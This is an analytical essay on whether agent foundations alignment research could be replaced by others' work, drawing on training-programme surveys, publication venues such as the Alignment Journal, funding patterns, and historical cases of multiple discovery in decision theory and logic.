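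They thought they had gained less in taste than in knowledge. This may be because taste takes longer to learn, or because gains in taste are harder to notice. Self-ratings can also fall when people learn something useful. The participant in Wentworth's six-week course discovered in the first session that they mostly had no views of their own about alignment, and such a discovery could lead someone to rate their own judgement lower than before.

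In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 72% of former participants called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. This gives some support to AFFINE's reliance on peer teaching. The less useful mentors generally had little time or less experience, which suggests that the amount of contact matters, as it did for the laser builders.

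Graduates' later careers would be firmer evidence than how they feel, but careers have many causes. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that when MATS asked former participants how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Someone could get a research job through any of the last three without having learned to choose better questions. People who have stayed involved are also more likely to answer such surveys.

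Selection is as hard to rule out here as in the study of prizewinners. *MATS fellow selection*, an analysis of the programme's applications, finds that mentors' ratings of participants were much the same across several successive cohorts. It attributes the limit on participants' quality more to who applies than to how MATS chooses among them. It also warns that MATS cannot yet tell whether people who reapply have improved or whether stronger candidates are more likely to reapply.

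### A test of teaching

A sound test would compare the research questions that trained and untrained people choose. A programme could select twice as many suitable applicants as it has places for and admit half by lottery. The other half would receive the same money to study however they liked. The lottery would make the two groups alike on average, even in qualities that application forms don't reveal.

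The programme would also have to track what the second group did. When utilistrutil and colleagues asked MATS participants how they might otherwise have spent the winter, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they might have done it with one. A comparison with such people would measure what the programme adds to the training they would have found anyway. A funder needs to know this added effect, but it will look smaller than the full effect of being taught.

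A year or two after the training, everyone in both groups would write down the questions they thought most worth pursuing, with their reasons. Benson-Tilsen favours paying newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years, which he admits would be expensive, and a programme could collect the questions at the end of that period. An editor would remove the names and rewrite the questions and reasons in a common style. Several years later, judges who did not know who had received the training would decide which questions had been worth asking. By then they could see which had led to results that other people used and which had turned out to be confused.

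Choosing the judges would be difficult. Wentworth's students would probably write about matching an AI's concepts with people's, and he would probably like their questions, so his approval would show that they had learned his taste but not that his taste was good. The judges should therefore include people from rival schools and from neighbouring fields such as logic and machine learning.

The test would also need many people. Suppose judges eventually approve 10% of the questions from untrained people, and training raises this to 20%. If everyone submits one question, the study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AFFINE's thirty participants are far too few, but MATS, with about 120 people at a time, could train enough in two rounds. Asking each person for several questions would reduce the number of people needed somewhat, but not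 proportionally, because one person's questions tend to be similar in quality.

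## Publication venues, commercial incentives and funding

Training more theorists does little good if they cannot afford to stay in the field. A physicist with a doctorate can apply to hundreds of physics departments, where the people hiring can judge her by her publications, but someone trained in agent foundations research has far fewer places to apply. The argument about replaceability depends on this difference, because if journals, universities or companies rewarded the work, other able people would probably take it up eventually, whichever group had started it.

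### From missing reviewers to missing successors

Suppose a theorist has a new definition of an agent and a theorem about it, and she sends the paper to a journal.

1. The editor looks for reviewers. A logician can check the proof but does not know why anyone would want the definition. Most of the people who do know are the author's colleagues or rivals.
2. The editor finds nobody suitable and turns the paper down, so it appears only online.
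3. The author applies for a university post. Nobody on the hiring committee can judge her work directly, so the committee counts papers in journals it recognises, and she has none.
4. Without a post, she cannot supervise doctoral students or teach a course, and most students never hear of the subject.
5. When she stops working, nobody is ready to carry on. There is also nobody to review the next theorist's paper, so the same thing happens again.

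Each step has a workaround. A nonprofit can pay a theorist's salary, as MIRI did, and programmes like MATS and AFFINE can provide some of the training that a doctorate would. But a nonprofit can close or change its priorities, while a philosophy department that loses its logician will often look for another. Researchers in established subjects are replaceable in large part because departments try to refill posts, and agent foundations has no similar practice.

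Repairing the path from publication to university posts to new doctoral students would also be slow. If a new journal published its first papers in 2027 and helped their authors get university posts two years later, those authors' first doctoral students might finish in about 2034. This route is unlikely to help much if very capable AI arrives before then.

### Conferences and forums

Most machine-learning research appears at large annual conferences. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for alignment theory, think these conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in AI capabilities and too little on conceptual understanding. A hurried reviewer can check whether a method beats earlier ones on a standard test, but there is no such test for a new definition of agency. Conferences also draw many of their reviewers from the people who submitted papers that year, so a theorist's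 reviewers will mostly be people who train models. The founders describe conference reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated, and add that conferences often do not support research that goes beyond computer science. Workshops, the smaller meetings that often accompany a conference, sometimes accept good alignment papers, but they filter quality poorly, and their papers do not count as formal publications in job applications.

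Alignment in general now has a place at conferences. AAAI (2025), the proceedings of a large AI conference, includes a 586-page volume for its track on AI alignment. The call for the next year's track, which the linguistics blog Language Log reprinted in *Alignment*, lists how to model people's preferences accurately as its first topic. That topic suits a researcher who trains models on human feedback much better than it suits Alex Altair, who is trying to work out what optimisation is.

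Agent foundations researchers publish mostly on forums, partly by choice. According to an EA Forum entry, the AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 to replace the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The new forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or journal, but that a forum could provide much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

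A forum is faster than a journal. An author can publish a result the day she finishes it, hear from readers within hours, and correct the post whenever somebody finds a mistake. In the long dispute below Altair's post about why he runs no experiments, an outsider questioned nearly every step of his argument in public, which few journals would have allowed.

Nobody has to read a forum post, and the journal's founders think that only the most popular work on forums gets deep expert review. If a difficult proof attracts no comments, its author cannot tell whether readers found it correct, dull or too long. A specialist who spends a week checking the proof gets no academic credit. Forum comments can help a theorist improve her work, but a hiring committee will give little weight to praise from commenters.

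### Proceedings for a theory conference

The organisers of ILIAD, the theory conference whose participants John Wentworth had praised, tried to provide a venue. About 120 people attended the first conference in Berkeley in August and September 2024, and its proceedings contain nine workshop papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers write that they had worried most about getting too few submissions, but that they received enough and the overall quality was good. They give the size of the proceedings as about 25 submissions but do not make clear which issue they mean.

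Reviewing was harder. The organisers had everyone who submitted a paper review two others, assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. The organisers found it difficult to keep a consistent standard and had other priorities. The issue took more than eight months, and they concluded that two months should be the maximum. They do not mention paying these reviewers.

For the second conference, in August 2025, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper. The total was about $850 per paper. Most first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors once the conference was over. This is weak evidence about the effect of payment, because the conference deadline may have hurried the reviewers and the organisers had not yet paid anyone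 when they described the results.

The organisers partly justify the project by citing game theory and cybernetics, which they say benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. Game theory is a doubtful precedent because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book had given it shared definitions in 1944, well before it had a specialist journal, whereas researchers in agent foundations still disagree about what an agent is. Kuhn remarked that journals usually arrive together with a first paradigm, but this does not settle whether a journal can help produce one.

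### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which its founders announced in 2026, grew out of these proceedings. Its scope fits agent foundations unusually well. In their statement of scope, the editors ask for claims that would still matter if any particular AI model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. A theorem would qualify, as would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They will normally reject a paper without review if it only introduces a benchmark or only reports what somebody found inside a model.

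They also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain the failure. This could be quite valuable in a field with so little feedback, because newcomers could read about the ideas others had already tried.

The journal should find it easier than most to recruit suitable reviewers. Its senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The founders plan to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. In one schedule they have suggested, a review of a paper with *n* pages earns

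*q*(100 + 20*n*) + 100*w* + 300*a* dollars

where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks before a four-week deadline, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the public summary and 0 if not. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early and came with the summary would earn $1,500. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper, and they compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

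Reviewers will be anonymous during review, but the journal will publish their names by default once it accepts a paper. Some reviewers, including most government employees and many foreign students, cannot accept payment for reviewing, so the founders intend to let them give it to charity. The founders also admit that academics could see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money.

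The public summary, called a "reviewer abstract", may be the most useful part of the plan for outsiders. For example, Daniel Herrmann wrote one for Abram Demski's paper at the 2025 conference on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. Demski gives conditions under which such an agent would not prefer to rewrite itself. Herrmann explains what the theorems establish and warns that the formalism is dense and the assumptions strong. He adds that anybody hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, because the paper's contribution is to clarify concepts.

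A funder could not learn any of this by having somebody check the proofs. Herrmann explains why the work matters to decision theory but does not discuss whether it would help align an AI system, so a reader who wants to know that still has to rely on somebody's taste.

The founders are less sure what to do about speculative philosophy. A reader asked whether they would accept work that was unclear even to its author but addressed the most important questions. One founder replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and that a new technical journal could damage its reputation by seeming even slightly lacking in rigour. He also said there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters, and asked for examples of papers it should include. The journal's list of subjects now includes moral philosophy, but its demand for precision probably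 still excludes the kind of work the reader described. It would probably also exclude Altair's notes on whether a rolling ball optimises until he had a definition to defend.

The founders had expected to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By late summer they were beginning to invite selected authors, and they planned to open submissions to everyone sometime in October. They had not announced any published papers, so it is too early to say whether universities will give authors credit for them.

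### Papers in other fields' journals

Journals and conferences in neighbouring fields have published some of the better-known results in agent foundations, so the claim that it has no venue is too strong.

- In 2017, a conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, which brings together computer scientists, philosophers and economists, published a short account of logical induction by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues.
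- In 2019, the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's extension of Löb's theorem to reasoners that can only search for proofs of limited length. Critch used it to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate where they would otherwise betray each other.
- In the same year, the journal *Theory and Decision* published Caspar Oesterheld's "Robust Program Equilibrium", which gets similar cooperation from programs that simulate each other.
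- In 2020, the *Journal of Philosophy* published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares defend a decision theory that MIRI had developed.

Academic careers in this area are also possible. Levinstein is a philosophy professor, and Oesterheld later did a doctorate with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, who directs a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University on cooperation between AI systems and now advises the Alignment Journal. Somebody with these interests has therefore found a supervisor in game theory and trained as a successor.

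These are a handful of papers from several years of work by a whole field. Each contains a result that could interest logicians, game theorists or philosophers who had never thought about AI alignment. The editors could find reviewers because the researchers had already turned their vague questions into problems another discipline recognised. A theorist who is still deciding which question to ask, or which mathematical object to use, has nothing to submit. Research taste is supposed to matter most at this early stage, so academic publishing gives the least reward to the part of the work that would be hardest to replace.

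### What a company can keep

Companies have a different reason to avoid such work. If an AI company finds a way to make its model follow instructions better, it can sell a better product within months and keep the details secret for a while. A general theory of agency might not be useful for decades, and it would then help anyone who read about it, including competitors.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a company can spend the same sum on either of two projects. A new training method would earn it $10 million almost at once. A theory of agency has a 5% chance of success, in which case it will be worth $1 billion to the whole industry in 15 years, and the company can capture a tenth of that. If the company discounts future income at 15% a year, the theory is worth

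0.05 × 0.1 × $1 billion / 1.15¹⁵ ≈ $0.6 million

to it. Society as a whole gets the full benefit and might discount at only 3%, so to society the theory is worth

0.05 × $1 billion / 1.03¹⁵ ≈ $32 million

The company will choose the training method, even though the theory is worth about 50 times as much to everyone together as to the company.

Yet AI companies do pay for some theory. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has worked at Google DeepMind, as has Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor and an editor of the Alignment Journal, whose interests include mathematical models of the risk that AI becomes misaligned. OpenAI's safety team has hired Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry and helped write a taxonomy of AI catastrophes.

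Companies also fund theorists they do not employ. Google DeepMind is a partner in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which is meant for basic research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI says that no organisation can solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams should test different assumptions.

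The calculation above leaves out several reasons for a company to do this. A serious accident could ruin it, good mathematicians may prefer to work where they can do theory, and some of its managers may care about the problem. So Soares was only partly right in 2015 when he expected companies to avoid problems that nobody knows how to solve even in principle.

But these companies mostly support theory about systems they are building or selling, and they also fund more practical safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has announced more than $5 million for 11 projects. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. A company can also move its theorists to more urgent projects at any time. None of this would much help someone who wanted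 to spend ten years on Emmy's problem of reasoning about a world that contains her.

### Philanthropists and governments

Most of the money for such a person has to come from donors or governments, and AI safety funding is growing quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares what some of the largest donors gave in 2025 with what they are likely to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
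|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Together these come to $490 million and $1.7 billion, though the totals may count some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another. They cover all AI safety work, and the share that goes to theory is probably small. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that a single research nonprofit received commitments of that size in 2025.

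The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller but has been friendlier to agent foundations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts its 2025 round at about $34 million, with 86% for AI. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes a grant to AFFINE, and the fund has also helped to pay for the Alignment Journal. It chooses grants by asking a few recommenders to estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, so one recommender who thinks highly of an unusual project can make a real difference. For 2026, the fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10 million to $20 million for its largest track, with six recommenders.

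Governments have also begun to fund alignment theory. The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each if it spends the full £27 million on them. In the Canadian part of the programme, the research institute CIFAR (2026) offers $165,000 for a year's work, with a possible second year.

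Much of this is theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* invites work on information theory, computational complexity and game theory, which AISI chose because it thought people in AI safety underrated them. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what happens when a designer decides what an AI system remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution.

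In both cases, established professors are applying the tools of their own discipline to AI. This supports Wentworth's view that alignment could recruit from other fields, and it gives alignment more people who might one day take up a neglected question. But these researchers brought their own questions, so they are poor evidence that anybody would take up MIRI's questions.

Government support can also stop abruptly, so a researcher can't plan a ten-year project around it. In February 2026, UK AISI said that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. The programme's website now says that applications are closed and that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

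### The demand for legible work

Funders receive far more proposals than they can study closely. Reviewing 800 applications would take more than 40 years of full-time work if each took the 100 hours that Open Philanthropy's staff spent on the case for MIRI's research. So funders prefer legible work, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to describe their problem and solution in no more than 500 words and to list up to five earlier outputs. AISI wanted clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, "clear, tangible outputs", and a team with a good track record. It also considered whether the results would meet the needs of industry or regulators. It normally pays grant holders monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and checks at the end that they delivered what they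 promised. The timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions.

Altair, who declines to give time estimates, could not honestly meet several of these requirements. A more flexible applicant might promise a few minor theorems and hope to do the important work on the side, but after several such grants, proving minor theorems might become her usual work. Wentworth describes a similar pressure towards easy problems, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks is worst for the most important problems.

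AISI did soften the effect. It welcomed newcomers to the subject and said it wanted work that went beyond incremental improvements. Each shortlisted applicant also had four weeks to improve the proposal with an expert, who could presumably help turn an obscure idea into a plan other people could follow. But a proposal had to be reasonably clear to be shortlisted.

However, legibility also keeps out bad work. People who cannot explain what they are trying to do are often confused in a way that never produces useful work. Some academics complain that alignment researchers are sloppy, ignore earlier literature and fail to answer their strongest critics. The organisers of ILIAD, who are alignment researchers themselves, think much of this is true. Writing for a sceptical logician or economist can expose a mistake that friends would have missed. Legibility also protects funders from simply paying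 the most confident or best-connected people.

How far this justifies the demand depends on how much good research varies in value. Suppose a funder receives 800 proposals and can support 60. Eight of the projects would be exceptional, 72 would be good, and the other 720 would achieve nothing. The exceptional ones are hard to explain, so each has only a 5% chance of looking legible enough to pass a first screen, compared with 50% for each good one and 10% for each worthless one. The funder could pick 60 at random from the proposals that pass, or skip the screen and pick 60 at random from all 800.

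| Type of project | Proposals | Pass the screen | Funded after the screen | Funded without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Good | 72 | 36 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Worthless | 720 | 72 | 39.9 | 54 |

On average, the screen gives the funder 14.5 more good projects but about 0.4 fewer exceptional ones, so it does harm only if an exceptional project is worth more than about 38 good ones. Funders' insistence on legible work should therefore worry anyone who thinks a few people with rare taste produce almost all the progress. If good projects differ only moderately in value, the insistence is welcome, even though it excludes half the good proposals and nearly all the exceptional ones.

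The numbers are invented, and 5% may be much too pessimistic, since Alan Turing's 1936 paper was both exceptional and clear to other logicians. A funder could also do better than a lottery by asking a few theorists to pick out promising proposals from the rejected ones, though it would first have to decide which theorists have good taste.

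## Evidence from multiple discovery and the loss of leading scientists

A funder's choice of theorists matters less if others would eventually find most of the same results. The sociologist Robert Merton thought science normally worked this way. In a 1961 paper, which the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* discusses, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently.

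Merton also pointed to how much scientists worry about being first. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains the argument, this worry suggests that when only one person made a discovery, somebody else was usually about to make it.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described a genius as equivalent to a considerable number of less talented scientists. He had found that other people also made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries, but that it took about 30 people to do so. This fits the concentrated case in the earlier model.

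Merton also attached a condition that people who cite him often leave out. He warned that if funders keep reducing the number of scientists working on a problem, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time. Historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many scientists a problem needs before its solution becomes likely. Agent foundations has had very few researchers from the start.

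### Counting the discoveries that only one person made

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous multiple discoveries prove only that multiple discovery is possible. They cannot show how common it is, because nobody has a matching list of everything that one person found alone.

Merton's own figures allow a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose that each possible discovery has μ independent discoverers on average, and that the number varies only by chance. The probability that exactly *k* people make it is then

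e^(−μ) μ^*k* / *k*!

and triple discoveries should be μ/3 times as common as double ones. Of Merton's 264 cases, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three, which makes μ about 0.85. On these figures, about 63% of the discoveries that anybody makes have a single discoverer, and nobody ever makes about 43% of the discoveries that are possible. This is a long way from everything turning up sooner or later.

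The formula fits the rest of Merton's list badly. It predicts that fewer than one of his cases would have six discoverers, but eight did. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in Merton's list and three other collections, one with 1,434 cases. The most likely reason is that some discoveries attract far more people than others, or are far easier to make. In that case, single discoveries are, if anything, more common than estimated. We also can't infer much about any particular theorem from the average.

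Measured rates of multiple discovery are lower than one might expect from Merton's list. Clancy describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in one database, found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins.

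Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. He warns that the rate could rise or fall over time, and that scientists are more likely to duplicate ideas they can already tell will be important. That tendency helps agent foundations very little, since most outsiders do not regard its questions as important.

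The Cold War was closer to an experiment. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow over four decades, and Clancy quotes economists who found that American mathematicians did much less work in the school's subjects than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. So a large, well-funded profession can fail for decades to reproduce what a distinctive school knows. But mathematics as a whole may have lost little, because it is unclear whether American papers improved much once the Soviet results arrived.

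### When two discoveries are the same

Any count of multiple discoveries also depends on how similar two findings must be to qualify as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn denied that the conservation of energy, a standard example, was one discovery that several people made at once. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) quotes him as saying that a disorderly set of elements appeared, from which others soon put the theory together.

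Whitty thinks theorems are easier to compare than whole theories. For example, around 1971 Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently proved roughly equivalent results about which computational problems are hard. Whitty also suggests such coincidences become less likely when a proof needs elaborate methods that only a small group knows, since the group's members will coordinate their work. Agent foundations uses less elaborate methods than the cases he has in mind, but it has few researchers, and they mostly know what the others are doing.

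Li and colleagues use a much looser standard. They count two papers as versions of one discovery if both displaced the same predecessor, meaning that later authors cite them instead of the earlier paper they built on. This can overcount simultaneous discoveries, since even the papers that displaced a predecessor most strongly had only a 0.62 chance of sharing a broad subject label with it. The measure can also miss a simultaneous discovery completely if one of the papers cites the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). The finding that breakthroughs usually come in multiples therefore depends a good deal on how a multiple is defined.

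One of their pairs is Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who both showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can settle every question in logic. Church published first. Treating the two papers as one discovery leaves out Turing's account of what a person can do by following rules. That account persuaded logicians who had doubted Church's definition, and it is the part of the work that Alex Altair takes as his model.

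Even so, Emil Post in New York described an almost identical imaginary machine in the same year without having seen Turing's. Two people can therefore independently do the kind of conceptual work Altair admires within months of each other. But all three men belonged to a field where people already cared about what mechanical procedures could do, whereas Altair's question about what optimisation is has no comparable audience.

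### Decision theories that choose policies

Agent foundations has produced enough finished results to check whether some of them were discovered independently. Its work on decision theory began largely from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expects the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the player to take both. Causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, recommends taking both because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, but players who follow this advice nearly always leave with $1,000.

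A later puzzle separates the proposed solutions more clearly. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 after heads. It lands heads, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now only loses money. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A theory that chooses policies tells the player to pay.

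The AI researcher Gary Drescher published his solution to Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real* (2006). He argued that an action can be a means to an end without causing it, if the action is connected in the right way to what the predictor has worked out. He would take one box even if both were transparent and he could see the million dollars.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described his "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong in August 2009, and MIRI, under its former name, published a long paper on it in 2010. The theory's agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its own computation everywhere that computation runs, including inside the predictor, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. However, it still revises its beliefs after seeing the coin in counterfactual mugging, so it refuses to pay the $100.

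In a post the same month, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same discussions, removed that last step. His agent judges its options by the beliefs it had before any observation. In February 2010 he corrected the theory so that the agent chooses a complete policy, a rule for what to do after every possible observation.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham published nearly the same rule in "Binding and its Consequences" (2010). He was writing about people who do badly because they cannot commit themselves in advance, and he formulated a theory on which they should do whatever it would have been best to commit to at the start, given their beliefs at that time. Like Dai's theory, it evaluates whole policies by the original beliefs and then follows the best one, so it also recommends paying the $100. Meacham did not describe the agent as a program or discuss what happens when other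 copies of it are running.

In 2012 another philosopher, Wolfgang Spohn, defended taking one box by a different route. He kept causal decision theory but had the player's model of the situation include the causes of her own decision, which also explain the prediction. His diagnosis resembles Drescher's and Yudkowsky's, but he did not propose choosing policies by the beliefs held before making any observations.

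Only Dai and Meacham therefore made strictly the same discovery, within about a year of each other. Meacham seems to have reached his version by working on problems in academic philosophy, without help from LessWrong. Drescher, Yudkowsky and Spohn share only a looser idea, which they published over a span of six years. People on LessWrong knew Drescher's book by 2009, and he joined their discussions, so it is not clear that he and Yudkowsky reached the idea independently. Philosophers had also argued since the 1980s, for other reasons, that it can be rational to carry out a plan that no longer looks best.

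If nobody connected with MIRI had worked on decision theory, the rule about policies would still have been published by 2010, but it might have had little effect on AI alignment. Later work such as Abram Demski's builds on Dai's version, and Merton himself noted that scientists often overlook a published discovery until someone rediscovers it.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The economist J. V. Howard showed in 1988 that computer programs can cooperate in this game if each can read the other's code. His program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays its opponent otherwise. If both players submit this program, the two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one. In 2004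 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea under the name "program equilibrium" and showed that programs of this kind can sustain a wide range of outcomes in other games.

A single extra space in the code ends the cooperation. In 2014, a group that included Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and several MIRI researchers published a solution to this weakness, which they had worked out partly at a MIRI workshop. Their simplest program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, although they might seem likely to wait for each other forever. The same theorem made the program in the earlier example take five dollars instead of ten.

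- Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
- Each of them will find it, so both will cooperate.
- The programs' logic can establish this much, so it can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate.
- By Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is provable. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can have quite different code, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The group also designed PrudentBot, a more careful program that exploits opponents that cooperate with everyone.

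The 2014 work cited and extended Howard's and Tennenholtz's, so it was not a rediscovery. Outsiders had raised the question 26 years earlier and named it ten years earlier. Others were also trying to remove the need for programs to have identical code. In 2013, Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge published a method that used software-checking techniques to let programs set conditions on each other's behaviour. In 2012, the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had used a numbering method from Kurt Gödel's work in logic to let contracts refer to one another.

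None of them appears to have used Löb's theorem. Without the MIRI group, game theorists would still have had programs that cooperate, and probably some way to make them less fragile, but they might have waited much longer for the version based on proofs. It is unclear how much its absence would have mattered, because Caspar Oesterheld later got similar cooperation from programs that simulate each other, although he was building on the 2014 paper.

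### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI made public in September 2016, is a better candidate for a discovery that only one group made. It treats the probability of an unproved mathematical statement as a market price. The prices count as reasonable if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The group proved that a computer can produce such prices and that these prices have many other desirable properties.

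The problem was old. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in 1967 about how to assign probabilities without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs, and Marcus Hutter and three colleagues published an approach to probabilities for logical statements in 2013. Some of the tools were already available too. By 2001, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory around the idea that no gambler should be able to get rich without risk. Researchers have also repeatedly found closely related results about combining forecasts. The New York Times' *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (2006) reports that two economists learned that others had found their rule for selecting forecasts at least 16 times since the 1950s.

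Yet nobody outside the group seems to have put these pieces together. The lack of a second discoverer since 2016 means little, because anyone able to find the result can now read it. The years before publication are more informative, since if the tools were ready by 2001, outsiders had about 15 years to find the result and did not. If outsiders made the discovery at an average rate of 0.2 times a year, a gap that long would occur only 5% of the time, while at a rate of 0.05 it would occur nearly half the time. The evidence makes a very high rate unlikely, but it cannot distinguish an average wait of 20 years from one of 200.

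| Result | Version linked to MIRI | Nearest outside version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy by one's original beliefs | Dai, 2009–10 | Meacham, 2010 | About a year at most |
| Taking one box because choice and prediction share a source | Yudkowsky, 2009–10 | Drescher, 2006; Spohn, 2012 | Three years before; two or three after |
| Cooperation between programs with identical code | None needed | Howard, 1988 | Outsiders were first |
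| Cooperation through Löb's theorem | FairBot, 2014 | None known | Unknown |
| Logical induction | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | None known | Unknown; at least 15 years if the tools were ready by 2001 |

Outsiders did best on questions that philosophers and game theorists already had reasons to ask, and less well on those that required combining mathematical logic with a theory of agents. The claim that nobody else would have done the work is therefore too strong for some of the best-known results in agent foundations, but quite plausible for others. These results are also among the field's clearest successes. A half-formed question that no other discipline shares is presumably less likely to be discovered twice, but it is also harder to tell whether losing it would matter.

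### When a leading scientist dies

Comparing dates can only suggest what would have happened without a group, but economists have studied cases in which a field actually lost leading scientists. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010), the best-known of these studies, examined what happened to the collaborators of eminent American life scientists who died suddenly.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 10,349 scientists who had won large grants, many citations, major prizes or similar distinctions. From these they selected 112 who had died unexpectedly at 67 or younger while still active in research. Sudden deaths suit the method because colleagues cannot prepare for them and because such deaths are unrelated to how well the colleagues' own work is going. Each of the 112 had an average of 47 co-authors on the staff of American medical schools, which gave 5,267 pairs of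 eminent scientist and co-author. The researchers compared each co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had not died.

After the star's death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 people, that loss equals the output of roughly two to four typical collaborators, in addition to everything the star would have published.

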